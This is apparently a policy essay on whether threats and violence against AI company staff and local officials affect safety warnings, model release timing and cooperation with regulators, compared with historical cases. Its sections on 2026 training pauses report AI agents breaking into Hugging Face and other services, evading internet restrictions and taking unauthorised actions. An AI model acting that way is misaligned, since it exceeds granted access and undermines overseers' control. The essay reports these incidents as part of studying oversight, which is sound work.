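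The argument for violence also depends on the premise that killing an executive would prevent the disaster, which is very doubtful while rivals go on building AI. Campaigners can therefore argue against violence without weakening their warning, and it would be sensible to do so often.

The evidence outside the Altman case is weak, because the two threats against Anthropic came from personal grievances. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative found at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Local disputes of this kind often concern electricity bills and noise.

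Attacks are so rare that an autumn without one reveals little about the effect of Coxon's resignation, even though so many people read his warning at once. At the rate of one attack in 19 months, the expected number in the 11 weeks after his post is about 0.13. Even if his warning had doubled the rate, there would still be a 77% chance of no attack in that time.

The companies would also share the blame if warnings were the cause. Altman, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Gizmodo argued that such warnings were partly a sales tactic, and that the executives who spread them are now telling everyone else to calm down. Lehane's complaint therefore looks inconsistent, but it could still be right, because a company can regret its own earlier messages.

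Even if a warning slightly increases the danger to AI staff, it may still be right to give it, depending mostly on whether it is true and whether anyone can act on it. An exaggerated warning endangers people without any benefit, and Lehane did say that many extreme predictions had not come true. Critics can answer that argument with evidence because it is about accuracy, whereas the bare claim that words have consequences applies equally to true and false warnings.

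### Does blaming critics silence them?

Plenty of opposition remained, even if the blame silenced some people. Wolfe publicly disagreed with OpenAI's policy chief soon after the attack, which suggests that OpenAI's staff could still argue about the subject. The three researchers dismissed in October also wrote that, until then, staff could raise concerns and disagree openly. Opposition outside the companies continued too. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) includes a photograph of a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July, three months after Krishnan and Lehane made their remarks.

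It may have had more effect on people who were already hesitant, such as a junior researcher wondering whether to sign an open letter. Krishnan works for a government that can investigate people, so his words could worry such a person more than Lehane's. Nobody has shown that anyone kept quiet for this reason.

Activist groups also have less reason to report a violent sympathiser if they expect officials to hold them responsible for every one, and this could damage their cooperation with companies. That cooperation has been useful at least once. In November 2025 the protest group Stop AI announced that one of its activists had disappeared and might be a danger to himself or others. According to Techdirt, the group said it had taken steps to notify security staff at the major American companies, although it knew of no specific threat. In early December police were reportedly still looking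 for him over the threats that had disrupted OpenAI's offices.

### Scientists who spoke about COVID-19

The best-known evidence on how threats affect scientists' willingness to speak comes from a survey of scientists who had commented publicly on COVID-19, which the journal *Nature* published in October 2021. Of the 321 who replied, 15% had received death threats and 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence. Six said that someone had physically attacked them. Those who reported the most frequent abuse were also the most likely to say it had greatly affected their willingness to talk to the media.

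The scientists chose whether to answer the survey, so its percentages may be far from the true figures for all scientists who spoke about the pandemic. About 48 of the 321 respondents (15%) reported death threats. If the survey reached 2,000 people (an invented figure) and everyone who had received a death threat replied, the true share would be 2.4%. The percentages could also be too low, because the most frightened scientists may have ignored a survey from a journal that was going to write about them.

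The link between abuse and willingness to speak is somewhat more persuasive, because it comes from comparing scientists who all chose to answer the survey. But the survey recorded their stated willingness, not how many interviews they later gave. The scientists who received the most abuse were probably also those who appeared in public most often, so some of them could have cut back a good deal and still spoken in public more than their colleagues.

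The survey asked about talking to the media, so it is most relevant to whether staff speak in public. It doesn't show whether frightened scientists published less research. University scientists can usually decide for themselves whether to accept an interview, while staff at AI companies often need permission. A threatened AI researcher may therefore find it easier to withdraw, because the press office can refuse interviews for her without her having to admit that she is afraid.

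### How British animal research became more open

British animal researchers faced far more violence than AI staff have. For decades many universities and companies said as little as they could about their animal work, and scientists kept their names out of the press. This may have protected individuals, but it also meant that the public heard about animal experiments mostly from people who opposed them.

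A few scientists spoke publicly while the danger was still serious. The Oxford physiologist Colin Blakemore continued to defend animal research after receiving bombs and death threats. In February 2006, hundreds of people marched in support of a new animal laboratory at Oxford, where intimidation had halted construction two years earlier. Laurie Pycroft, a 16-year-old, organised the march, and several of the university's scientists openly spoke in support. The number of supporters probably made this easier, because a scientist in a crowd is less conspicuous than one who speaks alone.

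Most institutions became more open later. By 2012 the main organisers of the campaign against Huntingdon had been imprisoned, and a poll showed falling public support for animal research. More than 40 organisations then promised to be more open. In May 2014, 72 universities, companies, charities and other bodies signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, which the advocacy group Understanding Animal Research had organised.

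The signatories agreed to be clear about when, how and why they use animals, to communicate better with the media and the public, to create opportunities for people to learn about the research, and to report their progress every year. The signatories are organisations, and none of the commitments requires an individual scientist to appear in public, so an institution could describe its experiments frankly while a nervous researcher stayed anonymous.

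The agreement has changed what institutions publish. It now has more than 120 signatories, many of which explain their animal research on their websites. The ten British universities that carry out the most animal procedures publish their numbers each year, and some laboratories have offered the public online tours. The agreement has had much less effect on public opinion. About two-thirds of British adults accepted animal research for medical purposes where there was no alternative in both 2014 and 2018.

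Violence on the scale of the Huntingdon campaign did not return, so the fear that openness would provoke it seems to have been mistaken. But the danger had fallen before most institutions became open, so the Concordat can't explain that decline. The Concordat's record also isn't evidence that openness would be safe for an industry whose opponents are still becoming angrier.

The collective part of the agreement would be easier to copy. A company that publishes an alarming incident report alone may attract most of the anger, which gives its staff a reason to soften the next one. If several developers published such reports in a common format on the same day, no company would stand out as much.

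## Effects on release dates and the pace of development

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has delayed a model because of threats against its staff. Such a delay would be hard to detect, because AI companies rarely announce planned release dates and outsiders usually can't tell whether a model is late. Both companies slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026, but the reasons they gave were about their models.

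### Why a threat might slow a release or hasten it

The simplest way for a threat to delay a model's release is to disrupt the work. A launch needs engineers to prepare the servers, testers to finish the safety report and managers to approve the result, and all of them lose time if police seal off their office. An afternoon's closure may not delay the launch, but closing the office for the whole week beforehand probably would.

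Leaders might also choose to delay a release. A launch puts a company in the news, so executives who fear provoking another attack may wait for a quieter month. They may also order extra safety tests, because an accident would put their staff in more danger when people are already angry. Short delays are more likely than long ones, which are expensive.

Managers may also respond to threats by keeping the planned release date to show that violence doesn't work, or by bringing it forward because they expect protests and new laws to make a later launch harder. Defiant managers are more likely to keep the date than to bring it forward, because their determination doesn't make safety tests any faster. A company in a hurry could cut the tests short, which would be the most dangerous of these responses.

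A threatened company might also keep a model to itself and use it for research. OpenAI's executives described GPT-5.5 as a step towards models that speed up AI research, according to ARY News' *OpenAI says new model adept at making AI better* (2026). A model can therefore be valuable to its developer before its release. Holding it back would also free the computing power that customers would have used. A threat could thus delay a release without slowing development, and might even speed development up. Outsiders would know less about the model, because developers usually publish a system card only when they release a model.

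### Two releases soon after incidents

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 13 days after the attack on Altman's home, and opened it to software developers the next day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Work continued between the attack and the release. On the day of the attack, the company's security team told staff that the offices remained open, according to Slashdot's *Suspect Arrested for Allegedly Throwing Molotov Cocktail at Sam Altman's Home*. Four days later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.4 for vetted security specialists.

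The best evidence of the original plan is a memo Altman sent to employees in March. He expected a "very strong model", codenamed Spud, in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirmed that Spud became GPT-5.5. The April release fits the memo, but "a few weeks" is vague, and Altman may have meant when the model would be ready rather than when it would be released.

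If OpenAI had privately planned to launch on 16 April, the day Anthropic released its latest model, and the attack had delayed the launch by a week, the public would have seen the same 23 April launch.

A rumoured release date is weak evidence that the firebombing delayed GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 release date* (2026), a web page last updated two days before the attack, recorded an unverified rumour that the model would come out on 14 April, nine days before GPT-5.5 was released. OpenAI had not confirmed that date, and the rumour could have been wrong. A long delay is unlikely in any case, because GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4, which Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, called an "extremely fast turnaround".

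OpenAI's plan is better documented for GPT-5.2, which it released on 11 December 2025, about three weeks after the lockdown of its San Francisco offices. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025), quoting The Verge, says OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December but moved the date to 9 December under pressure from competitors. The model therefore came out two days after the revised date but earlier than first planned. The lockdown is a poor explanation for the two-day delay, because OpenAI was reportedly still aiming for 9 December about two weeks after the lockdown.

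After Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, Altman declared a "code red" to concentrate staff and computing power on ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said this had helped but was not why GPT-5.2 came out that week, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). Customers such as Notion and Zoom had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI may have nearly finished it by the time of the lockdown. If so, there was little work left for a threat to disrupt.

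The code red also delayed several other OpenAI projects. Competition can therefore delay some of a company's launches and speed up another, even when no one is threatening its staff.

These two releases show that neither incident led to a long halt. They are not enough to show whether either incident caused a delay of a few days, because OpenAI has not published its release plans and launch dates often move for ordinary reasons.

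### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed or redirected some of their work in the months around the April attack, but the timing alone does not show that threats were the cause. The timing is most suggestive at Anthropic, which moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy from early April. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reported that this work took priority over research where necessary. Also in April, someone firebombed Altman's home and a man in Anthropic's lobby spoke of an executive being killed.

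But Anthropic had another reason to move the engineers. Around the same time, it decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. A company with such a model needs to protect it from theft, and product engineers are much better suited to that work than to guarding executives.

Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI to launch the much-anticipated GPT-5.6 following delayed rollout*, linked the launch of GPT-5.6 to a government review. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reported that the model became public in July and was the first American frontier model to go through a government process for approving releases. An observer could mistake this delay, too, for an effect of threats, because the launch followed a spring in which threats against AI leaders had surged.

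In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because of what it might be able to do in a cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

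OpenAI said it wanted time to strengthen its monitoring and the test environments meant to contain its models. The announcement came a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services.

Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks after disclosing that its models had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company had used the time to build an automatic monitor for its riskier training environments. Most training had resumed, but some environments remained closed until staff could check them by hand.

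In September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. OpenAI published a report, but news agencies still disagreed about what had triggered the pause. The Press Trust of India cited an agent that had got round internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. Days later, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

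Neither company mentioned threats against staff when it explained these decisions, and the press reports don't link the decisions to threats either. A company might hide such a motive, since admitting it could encourage more threats. But the companies' actions during the pauses fit their stated reasons. If Anthropic had stopped training to placate violent opponents, it would have had little reason to resume once it had built a monitor for its models.

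The pauses also show how long a company may stop when it thinks it has a strong reason. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than a month after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI had not published a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company can say how late the release was. A delay caused by threats would probably be shorter and, if unannounced, much harder to notice.

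Both companies paused training within five months of the April attack, but on present evidence the attack was not the cause. Someone who wants to use violence against AI companies might still claim that it worked, which could encourage an imitator. Companies therefore have a reason to explain each pause in detail, since people could easily take a vague reference to "safety concerns" to include the safety of staff.

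### Sony Pictures and the cinemas

In December 2014, threats forced Sony Pictures to abandon the planned release of *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. Hackers had broken into the studio's computers the month before and published its emails. On 16 December, nine days before the film was due to open, they threatened cinemas that showed it and invoked the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no credible intelligence of a plot against cinemas, but Sony cancelled the release the next day. The American government blamed North Korea for the hacking, which North Korea denied.

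The cinemas did more than Sony to force the cancellation of the film's Christmas Day release. Sony had told them that they could drop the film, and the largest American chains refused to open it on that date. Michael Lynton, the studio's chief executive, said on CNN that this had left Sony no alternative.

A cinema chain could have good reason to drop *The Interview* even if it thought an attack very unlikely. Suppose a chain expected to earn $5 million from the film over the holidays and $100 million from other films. If the threat frightened away more than 5% of the audience for the others, the chain would lose money by showing it. Cinemas also had to consider lawsuits. After a gunman killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012, victims sued the cinema's owner, and in August 2014 a judge allowed their claims to go ahead.

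Unlike most known threats against AI companies, the hackers' threat included a clear demand and a deadline, and each cinema stood to lose little by complying.

On 19 December, President Barack Obama said that Sony had made a mistake. The studio reversed its decision four days later. It put the film online on 24 December with the help of Google and Microsoft, and more than 300 mostly independent cinemas showed it on Christmas Day. No attack followed. Lynton said that Sony had always wanted people to see the film, so criticism may have hastened the reversal without changing his mind. Sony also had to find partners willing to release the film.

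The film opened in cinemas on the day originally planned, but in fewer cinemas than the thousands Sony had intended. Comparing only the planned and actual dates would miss this effect. Another company, New Regency, dropped a planned thriller set in North Korea, although the hackers had not threatened that film. A study of AI releases should therefore also record who can use a model at first, and what happens at companies that nobody has threatened.

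An AI developer depends less on partners for a launch than Sony did, because it can offer a model through its own website. Apple and Google could remove its app from their app stores, but people could still use the model in a browser. Cloud companies rent computing power to developers and also sell developers' models to businesses. A cloud company could stop selling one model but keep renting computing power to its developer, which would cost the cloud company much less than cutting the developer off. Losing that sales channel would reduce the model's sales but would not stop the launch.

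A cloud company that refused to run the model could stop or delay the launch if the developer had no spare computers elsewhere. But a cloud company is less likely than a cinema to yield to a threat, because it would lose a large customer. Customers who test a model before release have less power over the launch, because the developer can replace a frightened tester.

The government now has more power over an American release than most of these partners do, as the review of GPT-5.6 showed. If officials delayed a model because they feared public anger, a threat could affect its release date even if the developer was determined to go ahead.

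### What a proper test would need

A researcher would need to know the release date a company had planned just before it learned of a threat. Companies could save a dated copy of their release schedule each week, so that nobody could later change the old plan to fit what happened. They should keep cancelled models in the record too, since leaving them out would hide the largest effects. It would also help to record when staff started using each model, how many days they spent on safety tests, and who could use it at launch.

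To test whether threats delay releases, a log of threats would need to record when the people who set the release date heard about each one. A threat can't have caused a delay that they decided on before they heard about the threat. Launches attract publicity, and publicity attracts threats, so a study that only counted threats around launches could find a connection even if threats never changed a date.

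Researchers could compare the threatened company's delays with those of developers that received no threats in the same weeks. If the threatened company's models came out an average of 12 days late and the other companies' nine days late, threats might explain the three-day difference. The comparison would remove causes that affect everyone, such as a chip shortage. It would underestimate the effect of threats if fear spread to the other companies, as it seems to have spread to New Regency. A rival might also change its release date to take advantage of the delay.

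Detecting small delays would require a great many releases. Suppose lateness varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 days, for reasons unrelated to threats. The table gives the number of releases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a delay at the 5% significance level, assuming the releases are independent.

| Average delay caused by threats | Releases after a threat | Releases for comparison |
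|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 128 | 128 |
| 14 days | 32 | 32 |
| 28 days | 8 | 8 |
| 56 days | 2 | 2 |

With only two releases after incidents, a researcher could reliably detect only a delay of about eight weeks or more, even with the planned dates and two good comparisons. Three companies that each released a model every six weeks would together release about 26 a year, so they would take nearly ten years to reach the 256 releases in the first row.

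For short delays, a record of why managers changed each date would be better evidence than several years of release dates. Managers could write down the reason on the day they made the change, before they knew how the public would react, and let an outside auditor read the notes in confidence. A manager might write, for example, "moved three days because the launch team could not get into the office".

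## Effects on cooperation with regulators

Less detailed public reports don't prove that regulators know less, because a company that tells the public less may still tell the government everything. A company whose staff are threatened may share more with police and intelligence agencies because it needs their protection. It may also ask to leave names, sites and security details out of its reports, or keep inspectors away from its buildings and staff. Companies or politicians may use the violence to discredit people who want stricter rules. But a company tired of taking all the blame for AI might want more regulation, so that the government shares the responsibility.

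### What police and intelligence agencies learn

Reporting threats brings a company into regular contact with the police, but officers learn little about its models this way. When Anthropic reported the man who said he had bought a rifle, it didn't show the police his full messages. An intelligence agency would probably learn more, because if it suspected that a foreign state was pressuring an engineer's family, it would need to know what she worked on and what she had access to.

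OpenAI and Anthropic began cooperating with the US government on model testing long before the attack on Altman's home. In August 2024, they agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Government testing since April 2026 is therefore weak evidence that fear has brought the companies closer to officials.

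Needing protection could still make a company more compliant. If it relies on the FBI to investigate threats, it may hesitate to refuse the FBI's requests for users' data. But that would not necessarily help anyone who checks whether its models are safe, because a company can be open with the FBI while telling a safety regulator almost nothing.

### What the law lets companies withhold

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require frontier developers to disclose safety information, but they differ in how much of it the public sees.

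| Law | Main duties | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Redacted passages; the incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish similar documents; report incidents within 72 hours | Redacted passages; the incident reports |
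| Illinois's audit law | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | Redacted passages of the audit |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models for serious risks; report serious incidents; give officials technical documents on request | Most of the documents, which go to officials |

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows redactions on the same grounds. Neither mentions staff safety, although a company could argue that "public safety" includes it.

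A company would rarely need that argument, because neither law requires its published reports to name researchers or say where they work. Suppose a draft says that a named engineer in a named building got dangerous biological advice from a model in 12 of 50 attempts. The company could protect the engineer by leaving out her name and the building, and also leaving out "12 of 50" would protect only the company.

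The company must also explain each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted original for five years. An investigator who obtained it could then see whether the company had used public safety as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

New York will require large developers to give more sensitive details in a separate filing: their office addresses, the names of three contacts and, if they are privately held, a list of anyone who owns at least 5% of the company. Keeping the contacts' names confidential would do little harm, because only officials need to know whom to call after an accident.

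The California and New York laws don't list a threat against staff as a critical safety incident. Even the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. If a blackmailed engineer gave the weights to a foreign state, her company would not have to report the theft under either law unless it led to such harm.

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits. Auditors can see unredacted material, but the developer may set security and confidentiality rules for handling it, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The auditor,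 whom the company pays, may therefore be the only outsider certain to see the full audit.

The EU relies more on confidential disclosure. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that don't comply. Its officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to protect the physical infrastructure that holds them, so officials may ask about a building's security without publishing the answer.

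Companies have recently become more open about where their data centres are, the opposite of what one would expect if threats were making them secretive. In October 2026, six months after the shooting at Ron Gibson's house, the Associated Press' *AI data centers turn politically toxic as tech giants court skeptical communities* reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had stopped requiring local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and that Meta was reviewing its use of them. Amazon also promised to publish more about how much energy and water its data centres use.

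Secrecy had itself become a cause of hostility. In Tyrone Township, Michigan, a video showed officials refusing to say whether they had signed non-disclosure agreements with a developer. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* reports that messages then arrived from across the country saying the officials should be gutted and dismembered. The township had no data centre in development. Its supervisor, Greg Carnes, later said that the officials could simply have answered that they had signed nothing.

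### Chemical plants and nuclear sites after security scares

A government can restrict what the public sees without restricting what regulators see, as the United States did with chemical facilities. In the late 1990s, about 15,000 facilities had to describe their worst possible chemical accident, including how far a toxic cloud might travel and how many people lived within its reach. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had planned to put these scenarios online. The FBI objected that terrorists could search them for the deadliest target, and in August 1999 Congress restricted public access.

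The EPA still received every scenario, and state and local officials could obtain them for their work. Everyone else had to visit a federal reading room and show identification. Visitors could take notes but not make photocopies. They could read about facilities near their home or workplace and up to ten others a month. At that rate, it would take 125 years to read about all 15,000 facilities. The rule let people learn about nearby plants but made it almost impossible for them to compare plants across the country.

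After the September 2001 attacks, the EPA also took the rest of the facilities' risk plans off its website, including their accident histories and safety measures. People could still request this information. The EPA put much of it back online in 2024, then removed the search tool in 2025. The accident scenarios have stayed in the reading rooms.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, took its whole website offline in October 2001. It restored the site in stages, without documents that it thought could help an attacker. In 2004 it closed its online document library for another review and stopped publishing the results of security inspections. Its inspectors kept their access to the plants throughout. From 2006 the NRC published the cover letters of security inspection reports, which showed whether inspectors had found a problem but not what it was.

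Secrecy meant for security can hide an ordinary safety failure. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a factory in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes nuclear fuel for the navy. The leak could have started a nuclear chain reaction. The company reported it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which ordered improvements. But since 2004 the NRC had treated all documents about the factory as "official use only", so people living nearby learned of the leak more than a year later, from a report to Congress. After members of Congress complained, the NRC reviewed the withheld documents and released many of them.

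**Confidential reporting to a regulator is much better than no reporting.** The NRC could order changes at Erwin because the company had told it about the leak. But people outside the NRC could not judge whether its response was adequate, and local residents could not press for a stronger one.

An AI company whose staff are in danger could give a regulator its full incident report and publish a version without names or building details. Illinois falls short of this because its officials have no explicit right to the full audit, whereas the EPA received every chemical scenario. Setting a date to review each restriction would also help, because the EPA took more than 20 years to put the risk plans back online.

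### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that executives from six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and doesn't set out how the reviews should work.

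The companies then argued with evaluators over who would control publication of the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

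Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve the full text of reports. The dispute Reuters described was about trade secrets, not danger to staff.

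Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, so Faculty's parent has a commercial reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they broke Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk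 to. None of the four organisations will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Mowshowitz is right that the evaluators can see much less than an employee can, though OpenAI might allow more after the trial period.

An embedded evaluator is also an insider, so a thief could bribe or threaten her. A company might cite this risk as a reason to refuse access, just as Iran complained that international bodies had exposed its scientists. But six evaluators add very little risk at a company with thousands of employees, and OpenAI can vet them as carefully as its own staff.

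Staff safety matters more when evaluators interview employees. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Leaving out an engineer's name protects her well enough from a violent stranger, but if she fears dismissal, she needs OpenAI not to find out what she said. This rule may make her position worse, because Apollo might have to take her claim to OpenAI for confirmation.

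Some employees may already be afraid to talk to evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, said former colleagues worried about their personal phones being searched for messages to outside groups. OpenAI disputed his account. If he is right, employees' fear of the company hinders evaluators more than any known outside threat does.

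OpenAI's restrictions on access fit a wish to protect trade secrets or its reputation much better than a wish to protect staff. Transluce, for example, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed. If OpenAI mainly wanted to protect staff, it would probably concentrate on keeping visitors out of its offices and names out of reports. But it let METR and Redwood Research work on its premises months after the attack on Altman's home. The two organizations had planned a two-day visit to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but spent six days there over three visits after finding gaps in the data.

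Evaluators can easily lose access that depends on a company's goodwill. METR and Redwood acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. Danger to staff would give a reluctant company a respectable reason to end such visits, and evaluators would find it hard to object. A regulator with a legal right to interview staff could still meet them elsewhere or by video.

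### Using the violence in arguments about regulation

Opponents of regulation can use an attack to make its supporters look dangerous. Sriram Krishnan did this when he said that "doomers" had helped incite the attack on Altman's home. His White House colleagues want one federal AI law in place of separate state laws such as New York's, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If legislators came to associate warnings about AI with violence, they might be less willing to pass such state laws.

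This did not happen in Illinois. The legislature passed its audit bill on 29 May, seven weeks after the attack, according to BillTrack50, and the governor signed it in July. There is no sign that the bill would have been stricter without the attack.

Opponents of regulation can also try to discredit critics by linking them to foreign governments. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* warns that China, Russia and Iran are trying to stir up American opposition to data centres, but accepts that public worries about water, land and electricity are legitimate. Foreign propaganda doesn't make residents' complaints about their electricity bills false, so officials would still need to answer them.

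There is better evidence that some companies accept regulation than that they use the violence against them to resist it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology industry's fierce lobbying against the Illinois law. A threatened company might support such a law so that the government would share the public's blame if something went wrong. But it would also have ordinary commercial reasons, because a law binds its rivals too. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in September 2025, two months before the lockdown at OpenAI, so the later threats can't explain that decision.

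The industry has also resisted regulation since well before the attack on Altman's home. New York's original act required audits, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations that the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found were heavily influenced by industry. The governor signed the weaker version in March 2026. The White House accord in September let companies promise safety measures without a new law.

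Sharing responsibility with the government might move the danger rather than reduce it. If an official has to approve every new model, someone angry about a model may target the official. Local politicians who decide on data centres are already in this position.

### Threats against public officials

The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in tears at a public meeting, saying she had received threats over a new data centre. One caller had told the township that its leaders deserved "premature early death". In separate cases, police arrested two Illinois men over Facebook threats about local proposals. Police had arrested nobody for the shooting at Gibson's house when Scripps News published its report.

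Officials have received threats whichever way they voted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. The city council in Marshall, Michigan, banned new data centres for a year on 3 August 2026. Within ten days, police warned its members of a credible death threat connected with a data centre project. It was unclear whether the sender supported or opposed data centres. In Box Elder County, Utah, a commissioner who had approved a project said police were stationed outside his house.

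Like AI staff who face scattered threats, an official who expects threats from both sides can protect herself better by resigning or avoiding public meetings than by changing her vote. Her resignation can still change policy if her replacement has different views or if sensible people don't want the job.

Threats can also delay a decision. Salix, a town of 300 people in Iowa, postponed a vote on banning new data centres after Facebook posts put its government "in the crosshairs". The council met a week late and rejected the ban by three votes to two. There is no evidence that fear changed any of the votes.

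Lawful opposition explains most restrictions on data centres better than threats do. More than 500 towns have restricted them, far more than the number of known threats. In July 2026 New York's governor stopped new permits for large data centres while regulators spent up to a year writing stricter standards. The Atlantic Council described this as a response to community backlash. Wu reported in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that Maine's House of Representatives voted to block most data centres on the same day as the shooting at Gibson's house, so the movement behind that vote must have existed before the shooting.

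Protecting officials can make it harder for the public to take part in decisions. In Emporia, Kansas, police carried a teacher out of a city meeting for clapping. After the city received many angry messages, some of them violent, it moved its meetings online. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism, told Scripps News that people resort to violence when officials take away legitimate ways to complain. Probably only a few people would do so, but online meetings also make it harder for everyone else to be heard. A council could instead search visitors for weapons and keep the public comment period.

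Most known threats against officials concern where companies may build data centres, rather than how they must test their models. These threats could still affect frontier developers, which need data centres to train and run their models. Threats against state legislators or safety regulators would affect oversight more directly. An inspector afraid to sign a critical report could leave a dangerous model in use, even if the company had cooperated fully.
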